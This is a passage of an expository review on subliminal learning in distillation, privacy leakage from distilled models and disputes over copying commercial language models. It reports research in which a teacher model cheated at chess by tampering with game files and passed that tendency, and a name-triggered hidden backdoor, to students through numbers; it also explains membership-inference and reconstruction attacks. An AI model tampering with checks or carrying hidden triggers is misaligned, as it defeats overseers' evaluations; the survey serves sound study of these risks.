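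The factor W_hᵀW_h in the middle of the formula explains why a few more auxiliary outputs help so much at first. With three outputs, it lets only three independent directions of the hidden layer through. With many random outputs, it is close to a multiple of the identity matrix and lets all directions through about equally. *zroe1's Shortform*, a set of online notes, reports a matching pattern in trained students, whose hidden layers had changed noticeably in about as many directions as there were auxiliary outputs.

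K determines which inputs can teach the student. If the noise image and the digit depended on entirely separate weights, K would be zero and the student would learn nothing about the digit. Li and colleagues got better results from noise than from real digits, and suggest this is because noise activates more of the network. This explanation is less convincing than the rest of their account, because digits should share many weights with other digits, and the test compared accuracies instead of measuring K.

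The formula relies on approximations. It treats the network as linear for small changes in the weights, and it assumes the teacher takes a single training step, on the same digit later used to test the student. Real training takes many steps on many digits, and the hidden layer's responses change during training. Li and colleagues show that a term of the form M Mᵀ still appears in the longer calculation, alongside terms for these changes and for the other digits. They argue but do not prove that these extra terms average out like noise.

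Kitkana and Arora's measurements support it. At each training step, they compared the student's update with one that would have improved its digit classification. The cosine between the two was positive on 78 per cent of steps but averaged only 0.0075, so the updates were almost at right angles on average. When the researchers removed the small helpful component from each update, accuracy fell from 55.28 to 10.14 per cent, while the student matched the auxiliary outputs as well as before.

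None of this proves Li and colleagues' claim that a shared start is necessary. The algebra shows only that a shared start is enough, and their test with different starting weights changed two sets of weights at once, those of the hidden layer and those that produce the class scores, W_z. The student's loss doesn't involve the class scores, so its W_z keeps its random starting values throughout training. When the teacher started from the same values, its hidden layer developed to suit a similar W_z. A student with an unrelated W_z would compute the wrong class scores even from a perfect copy of the teacher's hidden layer. In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) similarly concluded from their own digit experiments that teacher and student need compatible output layers but not closely matched starting weights.

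### Preferences in lists of numbers

With language models, researchers usually create the teacher by writing a preference into its system prompt, an instruction the model reads before each conversation. Li and colleagues told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that it loved cats and thought about them all the time. They asked it to continue short sequences of numbers and kept only replies that consisted of whole numbers from 0 to 999. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model, without the cat prompt, on up to 10,000 of these replies.

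A student trained on numbers from a cat-loving teacher answered "cat" 91.1 per cent of the time when asked ten questions about favourite animals, 200 times each. The original model answered "cat" 3.1 per cent of the time, and a student trained on numbers from a teacher with no preference did so 2.9 per cent of the time. The preference therefore came from the cat-loving teacher's numbers, not from fine-tuning on numbers in general.

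Filtering a teacher model's outputs doesn't reliably stop its traits from passing to a student model trained on those outputs. According to a summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog of work by Cloud and colleagues, neither people nor other language models could reliably find the trait in the data. Traits also passed to the student when the teacher wrote code or chains of reasoning.

The argument from shared starting weights applies to these experiments only indirectly. A teacher with a system prompt has the same weights the student starts with, so the student has no weight change to repeat. The prompt changes the teacher's activations, and the student has to imitate the effect by changing its weights. Researchers disagree about how it does this and under what conditions.

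### Fine-tuning method and context

Most of these students learn through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute. It keeps each original weight matrix fixed and adds a trained correction, the product of two thin matrices whose width is called the rank. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, a rank of 8 means training 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

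In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect depends on fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). When the teacher preferred wolves, the student mentioned them in 1 per cent of its answers at rank 2, 50 per cent at rank 32 and 10 per cent at rank 512. The original model mentioned them in 9 per cent. Cat preferences transferred best at rank 8 and eagle preferences at rank 64. The effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights.

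Later results contradict the claim in their title. In *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* (2026), Lawrence Feng points out that earlier comparisons used one learning rate for all ranks, although the best learning rate varies with rank. With a suitable learning rate and enough data, owl preferences transferred at every rank and under full fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues also got transfer with full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, a small open model. These successes outweigh a failure at one learning rate, so LoRA probably makes the effect easier to produce but isn't necessary for it.

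Nief and colleagues' other finding, that much of the wolf student's preference was attached to the word "Qwen", stands. The student learned with Qwen's default system prompt, which identifies the model as Qwen. At LoRA rank 32, it mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of answers with that prompt and 13 per cent without it. Switching off the LoRA correction at "Qwen" alone removed most of the effect, and switching it on only there restored most of it. A test with a different system prompt could therefore miss a preference the student has acquired.

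### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a list of numbers that an experimenter adds to a language model's activations to shift its behaviour in a particular way. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the cat prompt acts much like a steering vector, and that the student learns to add a similar vector to its own activations.

Researchers computed the teacher's vector by subtracting its average activations with a neutral prompt from its average activations with the cat prompt. Fine-tuning shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote numbers, its students acquired almost no preference for cats. When they added the vector to a teacher without the cat prompt, the preference transferred. Undoing the shift in the fine-tuned student removed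 more than half of the effect.

This would explain why some preferences don't transfer. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, neither adding the vector to the original model nor subliminal learning produced the preference. Across 16 animals, the strengths of the two effects correlated at 0.75. Blank and colleagues also found that students learn random vectors. The student learns the vector from the numbers in either case, but its behaviour changes visibly only if the vector represents something in the model.

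Their explanation also covers failures to pass on behaviour between different models. A vector that represents cats affects which numbers a model chooses, but the effect differs between models. Adding the vectors of OLMo, another open model, made it better at predicting its own numbers but worse at predicting Qwen's.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026) provide evidence in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that these links between animals and numbers are largely accidental. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. The effect became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma, a small Google model, and 1.3 times as strong in Llama, whereas noise should have weakened it if the links were meaningful associations, such as cats having nine lives. Noise apparently adds accidental links, which the teacher and student share.

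Hadley and Gultepe disagree with Blank and colleagues about what the student learns. In their tests, students copied a steering vector when the teacher had one, but not when the teacher had a system prompt. The disagreement may partly come from how they measured this. Hadley and Gultepe compared both kinds of student with a vector made from requests like "Tell me about cats", while Blank and colleagues used the shift that the prompt caused. A student could learn that shift without resembling the vector made from requests. But Hadley and Gultepe also failed to train a steering vector directly on numbers from prompted teachers, which is harder to reconcile with the theory.

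Blank and colleagues claimed that subliminal learning in language models needs an optimiser such as Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately. But Tang and colleagues obtained it with plain gradient descent at a much higher learning rate. Cloud and colleagues reported that digit networks don't need Adam either.

### Number frequencies

A cat-loving teacher might simply write some numbers more often than usual. To test this, Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in 10,000 replies from a teacher with an animal preference. They then took replies from a model without the preference and replaced every number with a random draw from those counts. The new lists matched the teacher's frequencies, but no number depended on the prompt or on the numbers before it.

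These lists transferred 40 to 92 per cent as much preference as the teacher's own lists in three versions of Pythia-160M, but only 5 to 36 per cent as much in four versions of OLMo with a billion weights. By contrast, in earlier tests on larger chat models, the effect largely vanished when Cloud and colleagues shuffled all the numbers across GPT-4.1 nano's replies, which kept the frequencies but destroyed the order.

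In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2026), Schrodi and colleagues locate the signal in a few positions where teachers with different preferences would have written different numbers. Leaving those positions out of the student's training removed most of the effect. Number frequencies could still play a role, since a preference that changes the number at a few positions also changes how often each number occurs. How much of the effect survives shuffling seems to depend on the model, and no single experiment has established why.

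### Transfer between different models

Cloud and colleagues found that numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher had no effect on a Qwen student. This suggested that teacher and student must start from the same weights for behaviour to pass between them, but these two models also differ in many other ways. Tang and colleagues used families of small models whose developers had varied the starting weights, the order of the training data or the data itself. They also retrained two Pythia models after discovering that some released versions that were supposed to have different starting weights had the same ones.

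They trained thousands of students under varied settings and compared each one's probability of naming the target animal with that of control students. The table gives the share of students whose probability was higher than every control's, and how many percentage points higher it was for these students than for their own matched control.

| What teacher and student have in common | Share beating every control | Median gain | Largest gain |
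|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia: starting weights, not data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia: data order, not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo: starting weights, not training data | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| OLMo: training data, not starting weights | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
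| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

In every row, far more students beat all the controls than would by chance, so none of these shared properties is necessary. But transfer between different models is usually weak. The median gain of 0.8 points covers only the 19 per cent of students that beat every control, and the other 81 per cent gained too little to distinguish from noise. Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models also came after long training that damaged the student's general language ability.

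Tang and colleagues found more consistent transfer with on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores the student's own text. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 of the 30, the teacher made from a different model passed on more of the preference than one made from the student's own base model. However, the teacher assigns a probability to the word "bear" at every position, so the student can learn about bears directly even if the text never mentions them. When training used only the teacher's most likely tokens, removing 43 animal words from the loss sharply reduced transfer within one model and almost eliminated it between two Pythia models of different sizes. Much of this transfer may therefore be ordinary distillation on text that doesn't mention animals.

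The number experiments don't have that problem, and they seem to conflict with the digit result, where students with different starting weights learned nothing. The difference is probably that pretraining gives language models something in common that the digit networks lack. Two digit networks with different random weights share no structure, and the student never trains the weights that produce its class scores. Two language models have learned to predict similar text. Their output layers assign scores to many of the same words and numbers, and both models have already learned to use them. This makes their outputs compatible in roughly the sense that Brockers and colleagues describe, though the match is much looser than between two copies of one model.

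Tang and colleagues' tests on partly trained models fit this explanation. Early in Pythia's pretraining, the teacher and student had identical weights and the teacher had a near-perfect preference for its animal, but little of that preference passed to the student through the numbers. Transfer rose sharply only later in pretraining. Identical weights are therefore not enough for a strong effect, and something the models learn from text also matters.

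Transmission between two models can also work better in one direction than the other. Some partly trained models passed on preferences well but acquired few, and others did the reverse. In the on-policy tests, Pythia-160M passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion weights but acquired little from any of them. A single failed test between two models is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if the models swapped roles.

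### Imprecise copies

The student may not acquire exactly its teacher's trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how training on one teacher's outputs changed a student's probability of naming each of 30 colours, animals or cities. Training on the outputs of a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". In 75.3 per cent of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the one the teacher preferred. Often the two were closely related, such as colours of similar hue.

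A student may also pick up a teacher's interest in a topic without its attitude towards that topic. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, trained students on numbers from teachers that loved or hated cats. Students of the cat-loving teacher named a cat as an animal they loved 42 per cent of the time, and students of the cat-hating teacher did so 39 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for the original model. The teacher's attitude made more difference with the colour crimson. Students of a teacher that loved crimson named it as their favourite colour 65 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for students of a teacher that hated it.

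Amjith and colleagues used a Qwen model that handles both text and images. Training students on numbers moved their internal representations of unrelated photographs slightly towards those of the teacher's topic. The same Qwen model interprets prompts for an image generator. When a student whose teacher's topic was cats took over that role, the prompt "My favorite cute creature." produced a cat 8.9 percentage points more often. Colours and art styles hardly changed, apparently because they depend on a single word of the prompt, while the students' shift is spread over all the words.

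A student's weights can reveal a trait that is not apparent in its training data. Amjith and colleagues compared each student's LoRA correction with the model's representations of 12,688 English words. The trait's name ranked first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all 30.

### Abilities and hidden behaviour

A favourite animal is a simple trait that a one-line prompt can produce. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) asked whether a student can also acquire an ability from unrelated outputs. They invented a task that no language model could have seen before, which was to predict how a small neural network with random weights would turn four whole numbers into four others. A teacher based on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B learned the task from 50,000 examples, after which its predictions explained 92 per cent of the variance in the network's outputs.

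The teacher next answered general instructions and continued 250,000 lists of words. Dubiński and colleagues removed every output that contained digits or words used in the task. They trained a student from the same base model on the rest, using the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens. The student's answers then explained 38 per cent of the variance in the random network's outputs. The best linear formula explains 27 per cent, so the student had learned some of the network's nonlinear behaviour. When trained only on the text, the student learned to answer with four numbers but did no better than always giving the average answer. The effect was weaker with two other random networks.

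Improving an existing ability was easier. The same base model was 27.3 per cent accurate at counting how often a letter occurs in a list of words, and further training on the task produced a teacher that was 95.2 per cent accurate. A student trained on 11,000 of the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, without access to probabilities, reached 59.8 per cent. The best system prompt that Dubiński and colleagues tried gave only 29.8 per cent. A steering vector trained directly on letter counting reached 48.8 per cent, but it was never right when the count was higher than any in its training. The student got 11.1 per cent of those cases right, which suggests that it had learned more than a single vector can represent.

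Letter counting did not transfer to Nemotron, a model from a different family. Nemotron scored 9.8 per cent before training on the Qwen teacher's answers and 9.5 per cent after. Direct training on the task raised its score to 80.9 per cent, so it could learn to count letters but did not learn to from these answers. Tang and colleagues found weak transfer between different models, but their result concerns only preferences. None of these studies showed an ability transferring from one base model to another.

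Hidden behaviour can also pass through numbers. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Its students saw only numbers and the teacher's probabilities for them, yet they answered in French for 23.5 per cent of such prompts and for none with a male name or no name. Students trained on the numbers without the probabilities reached at most 17.0 per cent, and needed 50 times as many number sequences to do so. Unlike most of the students in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, these students acquired part of a backdoor without seeing its trigger, although they had the advantage of sharing the teacher's base model.

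In another test, the teacher cheated at chess by tampering with the game files, which was the only way to beat a much stronger opponent. Students trained on numbers it generated tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model.

Subliminal learning is a very inefficient way to copy an ability. The random-network student used five times as many examples as its teacher, along with the teacher's probabilities, and learned far less. Anyone who can ask the teacher to count letters would do better to train a student on its counts. Subliminal learning is more relevant to what a student picks up by accident when it shares a base model with its teacher. The main Magpie student did share one, so some of its improvement may have come from subliminal learning and not from the content of the conversations. Training a student from a different base model on the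 same conversations would help to separate the two.

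## What a copy reveals about the teacher's private training data

Someone who copies a teacher model may learn something about its training data without receiving them, because the teacher's weights and outputs depend on those data. Even so, papers on data-free distillation often describe it as good for privacy because the training data stay with their owner. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Small Scale Data-Free Knowledge Distillation*, write that it avoids "privacy, security, and proprietary risks". Shao and colleagues say that models trained on medical data or users' photographs "do not involve user privacy and can be published".

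How much this matters depends on what the owner wants to protect. A hospital might want to protect individual records, such as one patient's scan, and also the general character of its dataset, such as which diseases and types of scan it covers. A company may care more about the commercial value of what a model learned from its data. An accurate copy captures that value. It also reveals much of the dataset's general character, because a classifier works only if it has learned what its classes usually look like. Whether it reveals individual records is harder to predict, and researchers have mostly studied this using membership inference.

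### Membership inference against a student

In membership inference, someone who already has a record tries to work out whether a model's training set contained it. If the model was trained on the records of a cancer clinic's patients, the answer alone can reveal a diagnosis.

Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues tested whether distillation protects the teacher's private training data in *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (2023). They split each of four datasets in two, trained a teacher on one part, and had it label the other part for the student. For CIFAR-10, they first removed 5,275 duplicates, then gave 30,000 images to the teacher and 14,725 to the student. The student never saw the records that the attack targeted.

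The attacker starts by repeating the whole procedure many times, with the record in the teacher's training set in half of the runs and absent in the other half. For each practice student, they measure the logit of the record's correct class. They then fit one bell curve to the logits from each half and compare how well the two curves explain the logit z of the real student:

ratio = p_in(z) / p_out(z)

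Suppose the average logit is 6 when the teacher trained on the record and 4 when it didn't, with a standard deviation of 1 in each case. A logit of 5.5 is then 2.7 times as likely if the record was in the training set as if it wasn't.

On average, the attack worked less well on students than on teachers, but some records got almost no protection. For 5 per cent of the records in each dataset, the attack's accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points (CIFAR-10), 5 points (shopping records) and 4 points (hospital records). Jagielski and colleagues say that a "large fraction" of records were nearly as exposed as before, which seems too strong for these figures.

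A record can affect the student because it changes the teacher's answers to other inputs. In one striking example, including a picture of a red parrot in the teacher's training set made the teacher more likely to label other reddish pictures as birds. The attack correctly identified whether the parrot was in the training set 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It used only predictions for ten other images, two of which showed birds. The indirect attack was much weaker overall. With a threshold that wrongly flagged one non-member in 10,000, it found about one member in 1,000.

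The attack is considerably more successful when the student's inputs include near-duplicates of the teacher's records. It is also considerably more successful when the attacker can add mislabelled copies of a record to the teacher's training set, which makes both teacher and student leak more. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 4 had a milder effect, letting the attack find about four times as many members at a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000. The strongest version of the attack requires the attacker to know which inputs the student trained on.

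### Students that trained only on synthetic images

The students in those experiments learned from real images of the same kind as the teacher's. In *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?*, Zhao and Zhang (2025) ran a similar attack on students trained from CIFAR-10 teachers with the fast data-free method of Fang and colleagues (2022). They tested 500 deliberately mislabelled images, each in the training sets of half of their 32 teachers. The table gives the share of these images that the attack identified as training data while wrongly flagging one non-member in 1,000.

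| How the final model trained | Accuracy | Members found |
|---|---|---|
| Directly on the private images | 94.78% | 100% |
| Data-free distillation | 92.09% | 43.38% |
| On the private images, with some protective noise | 90.36% | 9.31% |
| On the private images, with more protective noise | 83.26% | 0.40% |

The data-free student revealed more than four times as many members of the private training set as a model trained directly on the private images with differential privacy. That model's training limited how much any one record could change the weights and added random noise to each update. The differentially private model was less accurate than the student by less than two points.

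Mislabelled images are a worst case, because a model can learn a wrong label only by memorising the image. An ordinary photograph of a cat leaks less, though the experiment doesn't show how much less. The worst case matters because real datasets contain unusual records, such as those of patients with rare diseases. *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* also found that students trained on a teacher's soft labels gained accuracy on examples the teacher had memorised, even though those examples were not in the students' training data.

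Zhao and Zhang think that some synthetic images activate what the teacher memorized about a private image without resembling it. They show a pair of images with a structural similarity of only 0.17, where identical images would score 1, but the teacher's logits for the two had a correlation of nearly 0.999. Two lists of ten logits can match by coincidence, so this pair illustrates their explanation but doesn't prove it. The leak in the student is stronger evidence that training on images that don't resemble the private ones is not enough to protect privacy.

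A membership inference attack can score low even when private data has obviously leaked. Zhao and Zhang tested methods that compress a training set into a small number of synthetic images. One method started from real private images, and membership inference found only 1.51 per cent of the members, but the finished images still looked almost exactly like the private ones.

### Language-model students

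In *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three language models on 5,500 instructions with answers, which stood in for private data. They distilled these teachers into students by six methods, using another 5,500 instructions, and ran seven attacks on the students. They measured each attack by its AUC, which is the chance that it gives a higher score to a random example from the private data than to a random example outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

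The best attacks had AUCs of 0.93 to 0.98 against the three teachers, and 0.64 to 0.83 against students, depending on how the students were distilled. But the attacks identified few members with confidence. When the attacks on the GPT-2 students wrongly flagged 5 per cent of non-members, they flagged only 6.4 to 7.4 per cent of members on average.

Smaller students leaked less, and so did students trained with the reverse KL divergence. Training on the teacher's text alone was no safer. For OPT, one of the three teachers, attacks on text-trained students identified about a third more of the teacher's private training examples than attacks on its other students, at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the teacher's answers contained sentences from its private data, which the student then learned directly.

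The researchers also looked for memorised passages by giving each student the beginning of a private record. For 11.35 per cent of the samples, the student reproduced as many tokens as its teacher. The tasks with the most reproduced text, which included answering questions about a supplied passage, were among the hardest for membership inference. The answer to such a question is often in the passage, so a model may reproduce it without having memorised anything, and the 11.35 per cent figure may overstate the leak.

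*On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation* (Cui, Zhang and Pei, 2025) reports less benefit from distillation. In its tests, attacks were about as accurate on students as on teachers, and the students protected member records less well than the teachers did.

Private data can also enter during copying. In some forms of on-policy distillation, the teacher scores the student's text using a reference answer that the student doesn't see, such as a doctor's confidential notes on a case. *Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker can tell from the finished student which cases the teacher saw. The attacker must already know the case and its reference answer, and also needs the teacher, the student's base model and the training settings.

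The attacker has the student write eight answers and compares its probability for each token with those of eight reference models trained without the case:

d = ln p_student(token) − maxₖ ln p_k(token)

A positive d means the student gives the token a higher probability than any reference model does. In one mathematics test, this happened for only 7 per cent of tokens, but most of the largest positive gaps came from members. The attack therefore counts positive gaps in full and gives little weight to negative ones. Its AUC averaged 0.875 across fifteen students, while the best earlier attack on each student averaged 0.614. Hiding the probabilities helped only partly, because an attacker who could see only the student's next word still reached AUCs of 0.66 to 0.85.

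### Do rebuilt images show real records?

Copiers who use the teacher's weights to generate images usually recover what is typical of a class. A volcano generated by DeepInversion, for example, need not match any photograph in the training set. The stored batch-normalisation statistics also describe the training set as a whole better than they describe any one image.

Whether a typical image of a class is private depends on what the classes are. *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2025) points out that each class in a face-recognition model is a person, so a typical image can reveal what that person looks like. In a model that diagnoses diseases, a typical image shows only what the disease looks like, which is public knowledge. Recovering one patient's scan would be a more serious leak.

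Li and colleagues measure that kind of leak by matching each rebuilt image with the closest real training image. They count how many training images have a match and measure how close each match is. Even the strongest attack left many face photographs without a match. The count probably overstates what attacks recover, because a rebuilt face can be closer to one photograph than to the others without being close to it.

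Reports of success rates above 90 per cent for rebuilding faces need similar caution. Researchers usually train a second classifier on the same private faces and count a rebuilt face as a success if that classifier identifies it as the intended person. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) tested three such classifiers on rebuilt faces that did not look like the intended person. The classifiers still identified 74, 89 and 98 per cent of these faces as that person. When ordinary photographs of other people were each paired with a random name, the classifiers matched the photograph to that name less than 1 per cent of the time.

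The comparison with ordinary photographs is generous, because nobody had adjusted them to fool a model. The result still shows that the usual test can't distinguish a good likeness from an image that only makes the model give the right answer. A realistic image is also weak evidence, since many of these attacks use an image generator already trained on public faces.

*DiffMI* (2025) defends a version of the usual test, arguing that a rebuilt face breaches someone's privacy if it matches that person on face-recognition systems the attack didn't use. Such an image could help an impostor get past a face check, which is a serious harm. But Ho and colleagues' results show that an image built using one model can also match a person on another model without showing that person's face.

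### Recovering training data from weights

Someone with the teacher's weights can also try to reconstruct the training set itself. Training moves the weights in directions that depend on the training examples, so the total change is roughly a weighted sum of their gradients:

θ_final − θ_start ≈ Σᵢ αᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)

*Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) searches for inputs x and multipliers α that satisfy this relation. The attacker therefore needs to know the change in the weights, not only their final values.

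*A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (2025) found that such reconstruction starts to work when the number of parameters exceeds the number of training examples times the number of values in each. Some of its reconstructed images looked the same as the originals. But its tests on neural networks used small training sets and very wide networks, and counted only the parameters in the last layer. A standard ResNet-18 with ten classes has 5,120 weights in that layer, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so by this rule the network could reveal fewer than two images.

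The attacker also needs to know something about the data. According to *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025), reconstructions became much worse when the attacker didn't know the range of the inputs, such as pixel values between 0 and 1. Adding a secret constant to the training data also protected it. Without this precaution, the owner of an image model has little protection, because an attacker can guess the usual pixel range.

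A language model's inputs can't change by tiny amounts, so *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for public texts that would have a similar effect in training to the private data. The method starts with a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model labels a large collection of Wikipedia passages, and the method calculates how training on each passage would change the original model. It then picks passages one at a time so that their combined effect would move the original weights towards the fine-tuned ones.

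The table shows the accuracy of GPT-2 models trained on 1,000 of these passages.

| Task | Random passages | Selected passages | Real training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 65.62% | 80.05% | 88.32% |
| Encyclopedia categories (DBPedia) | 40.15% | 59.91% | 88.01% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 55.21% | 63.79% | 80.87% |

The selected passages closed between a third and nearly two thirds of the accuracy gap to the real data, but they were hardly more similar to the real texts than random passages were. On AG News, their measured distance from the real texts was 1.07, compared with 1.11 for random passages. The accuracies may be slightly higher than a real copier would get, because Morris and colleagues used a validation set to choose the best version of each model.

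Synthetic images can preserve even more of this usefulness. Liu and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 students trained on 5,000 synthetic images with students trained on 5,000 real ones. The synthetic images always produced better students, probably because they came from a teacher that had trained on all 50,000 real images. An owner who releases the weights but keeps the dataset private therefore protects less of the dataset's commercial value than it may seem.

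### A guarantee from noisy votes

Attacks can show that a model leaks, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is safe. *Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles*, or PATE, provides a mathematical limit instead. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, divide the private data into 250 separate parts and train one teacher on each. To label a public image, all the teachers vote. The system adds random noise to each class's vote count and reveals only the class with the highest total:

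answer = argmaxⱼ [nⱼ + Lap(1/γ)]

Here nⱼ is the number of votes for class j, and Lap(1/γ) is a random number whose average size is 1/γ. With γ at 0.05, the noise raises or lowers each count by 20 votes on average. The student trains on these answers, and the owner publishes only the student.

Because each record belongs to one teacher, adding or removing it can change at most one vote. Suppose 126 teachers vote that an image shows a 7 and 124 vote that it shows a 1. If one record makes a teacher switch from 7 to 1, the vote becomes a tie, and without noise that record could decide the answer. With noise, and ignoring the other digits, 1 wins 47.5 per cent of the time before the switch and 50 per cent after it, so the answer reveals almost nothing about the record. The noise rarely changes the winner when the teachers mostly agree. If 200 vote for 7, 30 for 1 and 20 for 9, it does so less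 than 0.2 per cent of the time.

This is an example of differential privacy. A procedure M has this property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The privacy parameter ε limits how much any one record can affect the output, and a smaller ε means a stricter limit. The other parameter, δ, allows a tiny chance of exceeding that limit. One noisy vote has an ε of 2γ, or 0.1 here, so a record can change the probability of any answer by a factor of at most 1.105.

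The limit weakens as the student asks for more labels. A standard formula gives an ε of 5.8 for 100 votes and 26 for 1,000. Papernot and colleagues proved tighter limits by using the fact that a vote reveals less when the teachers strongly agree. They also reduced the number of votes by letting the student learn from both labelled and unlabelled images.

| Dataset | Votes used | ε | Student | Model without privacy |
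|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 2.04 | 98.00% | 99.18% |
| MNIST | 1,000 | 8.03 | 98.10% | 99.18% |
| SVHN | 500 | 5.04 | 82.72% | 92.80% |
| SVHN | 1,000 | 8.19 | 90.66% | 92.80% |

On MNIST, 900 extra votes weakened the privacy guarantee and helped the student classify one more of the 1,000 test images correctly. On SVHN, the extra votes raised the student's accuracy by eight percentage points. The students also had about 10,000 real, unlabelled images of the same kind as the private ones, which a copier with no suitable data wouldn't have.

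These values of ε permit different amounts of leakage. Suppose an attacker initially gives a record a 50 per cent chance of being in the training set. Leaving δ aside, an ε of 2.04 means that studying the student can't raise the attacker's estimate above 88 per cent. With an ε of 8.19, the limit is 99.97 per cent, which is almost no restriction. Actual attacks may fall far short of these limits. When Lu and colleagues trained students with an ε of about 8, their attack did no better than guessing. The protection also reduced what the students learned, cutting their gain in mathematics from 5.0 points to 1.7 and almost eliminating their gain on medical questions.

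*Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (2018) switched to Gaussian noise, which is less prone to extreme values. Its method also checked that the teachers agreed strongly before giving an answer. The 2018 tests favoured Gaussian noise, but *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian* (2025) found that both kinds gave nearly the same balance of privacy and accuracy. With either kind, PATE needs enough data to train many separate teachers. In the MNIST experiment, the average teacher was only 83.86 per cent accurate.

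### Why students inherit the guarantee

A student of a differentially private teacher has the same guarantee as the teacher, whatever method the copier uses. Suppose M turns a dataset into a teacher, and a copying procedure g turns that teacher into a student. For any set S of possible students, let A be the set of teachers that g would turn into one of them. Then

Pr[g(M(D)) ∈ S] = Pr[M(D) ∈ A] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ A] + δ = e^ε · Pr[g(M(D′)) ∈ S] + δ

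The same argument holds if g also uses random numbers or public images, because it holds for each fixed choice of them and therefore on average. This property, called post-processing, applies to searching for images, training a generator and fine-tuning on text.

PATE's privacy guarantee fails if the copier uses private data beyond the teachers' noisy votes. Using an activation record computed from the private images without added noise would break the guarantee, and choosing the best student by its accuracy on private validation images could also break it. The guarantee doesn't cover the individual teachers, which train without any protection, so the owner must keep them secret.

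The guarantee also covers one record at a time, so a patient with ten scans in the dataset gets weaker protection than a patient with one. The guarantee doesn't hide facts that many records share, because the student has to learn those to be accurate. It doesn't protect the data's commercial value either, since a competitor who obtains the MNIST student gets a classifier that is 98 per cent accurate.

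## Distillation of commercial models: the accusations and the evidence

Differential privacy doesn't protect a trained model's commercial value, which is at the centre of the largest public disputes over copying. Since early 2025, US developers have accused Chinese competitors of collecting answers from their language models without permission and training their own models on those answers.

Distillation yields much less than stealing a model's weights. Someone with stolen weights needs only the hardware to run the model, and can also fine-tune it or inspect its activations. A distiller gets only text, and still needs a pretrained model, the chips to train and serve it, and prompts that cover the skills they want. Moonshot AI, one of the accused Chinese companies, released a model with 2.8 trillion parameters in July 2026, which it had to pretrain even if it took text from other companies'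 models.

A distiller mostly saves the later work of turning a pretrained model into a capable one. In DeepSeek's own experiment, a 32B model distilled from R1 beat the same base model trained by reinforcement learning alone, which gives some idea of how large the saving can be. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that copying takes a fraction of the time and cost of independent development, but that copying on a large scale still requires advanced chips.

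### The accusations up to July 2026

OpenAI was the first to complain publicly, in early 2025. According to Just Security, a legal and policy journal, OpenAI later told a US House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to access US models. In February 2026, Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that seemed designed to copy the reasoning of its Gemini model in languages other than English. Google says it noticed the campaign as it happened and protected the model's internal reasoning.

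Later that month, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and says the companies got round this by using resellers that operate large networks of accounts.

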